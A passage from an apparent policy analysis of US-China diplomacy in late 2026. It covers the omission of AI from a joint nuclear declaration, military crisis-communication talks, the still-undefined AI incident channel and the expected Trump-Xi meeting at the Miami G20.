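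The leaders had an obvious opportunity to put human control over nuclear weapons in writing. On the day of the summit, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a four-point joint declaration on nuclear weapons, UN reform, oil products and the powers of international courts. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the three leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They do not mention AI. A sentence on human control would have repeated what Washington and Beijing had said in 2024, with Russia joining them. The three countries could still take this up in the promised dialogue.

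The two militaries also met in November. Their annual working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Naval and air safety specialists met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

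AI does not appear in the published accounts of either meeting, which is unsurprising because the first took place before the Shenzhen summit and the second overlapped with it. But the officials at these meetings would have to turn Bessent's claim into instructions for ships and aircraft, so their 2027 meetings will be a better test of it than another interview.

### The incident channel

In his November speech, more than six weeks after the September announcement, Bessent described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish. No public source names a contact in either capital, describes the equipment or reports that anyone has used the channel.

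The lack of any reported use proves little. There may have been no incident serious enough to report, and a government that received an alert might keep it secret, particularly if the incident involved a weakness that companies had not yet fixed. The absence of named contacts is stronger evidence, because governments can usually reveal safely which office handles a subject. The Pentagon, for example, published the names and titles of the two officials who led the November talks on crisis communications.

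The military talks were more advanced than the AI channel in other ways too. Their working group meets every year, and in November it discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. But the Pentagon's summary does not mention the memorandum on crisis communication, which China said in its September list would be concluded as soon as possible. If the two militaries need more time to finish an agreement on a subject they have discussed for years, a new channel for AI incidents may take even longer.

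Setting up a hotline can be quick once the details are settled. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line working on 30 August, ten weeks later. By early December 2026, about ten weeks had also passed since the Washington summit, but Trump and Xi had announced their channel before settling such details.

### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Xinhua reported in September that the two presidents intended to attend each other's summits, and Trump has already been to Shenzhen.

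Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. According to AsiaOne, the presidents still have to finalise the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce in their trade war. BigGo Finance reports that they already agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce, which expires in January. AsiaOne's more cautious account seems more reliable, since Bessent gave no specifics about what he called a "robust discussion" of trade. He said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

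Neither report lists AI among the business left for Miami. The subject could still come up, as it did at the three earlier summits, and the Chinese side may be under pressure to raise it. Thorbecke argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. The G20 is unlikely to produce binding rules on AI while Trump, who opposes them, is the host. A private meeting between Trump and Xi would be a better place to make progress. They could name an office in each capital and set a date for a first test message without settling their disagreement over global governance.
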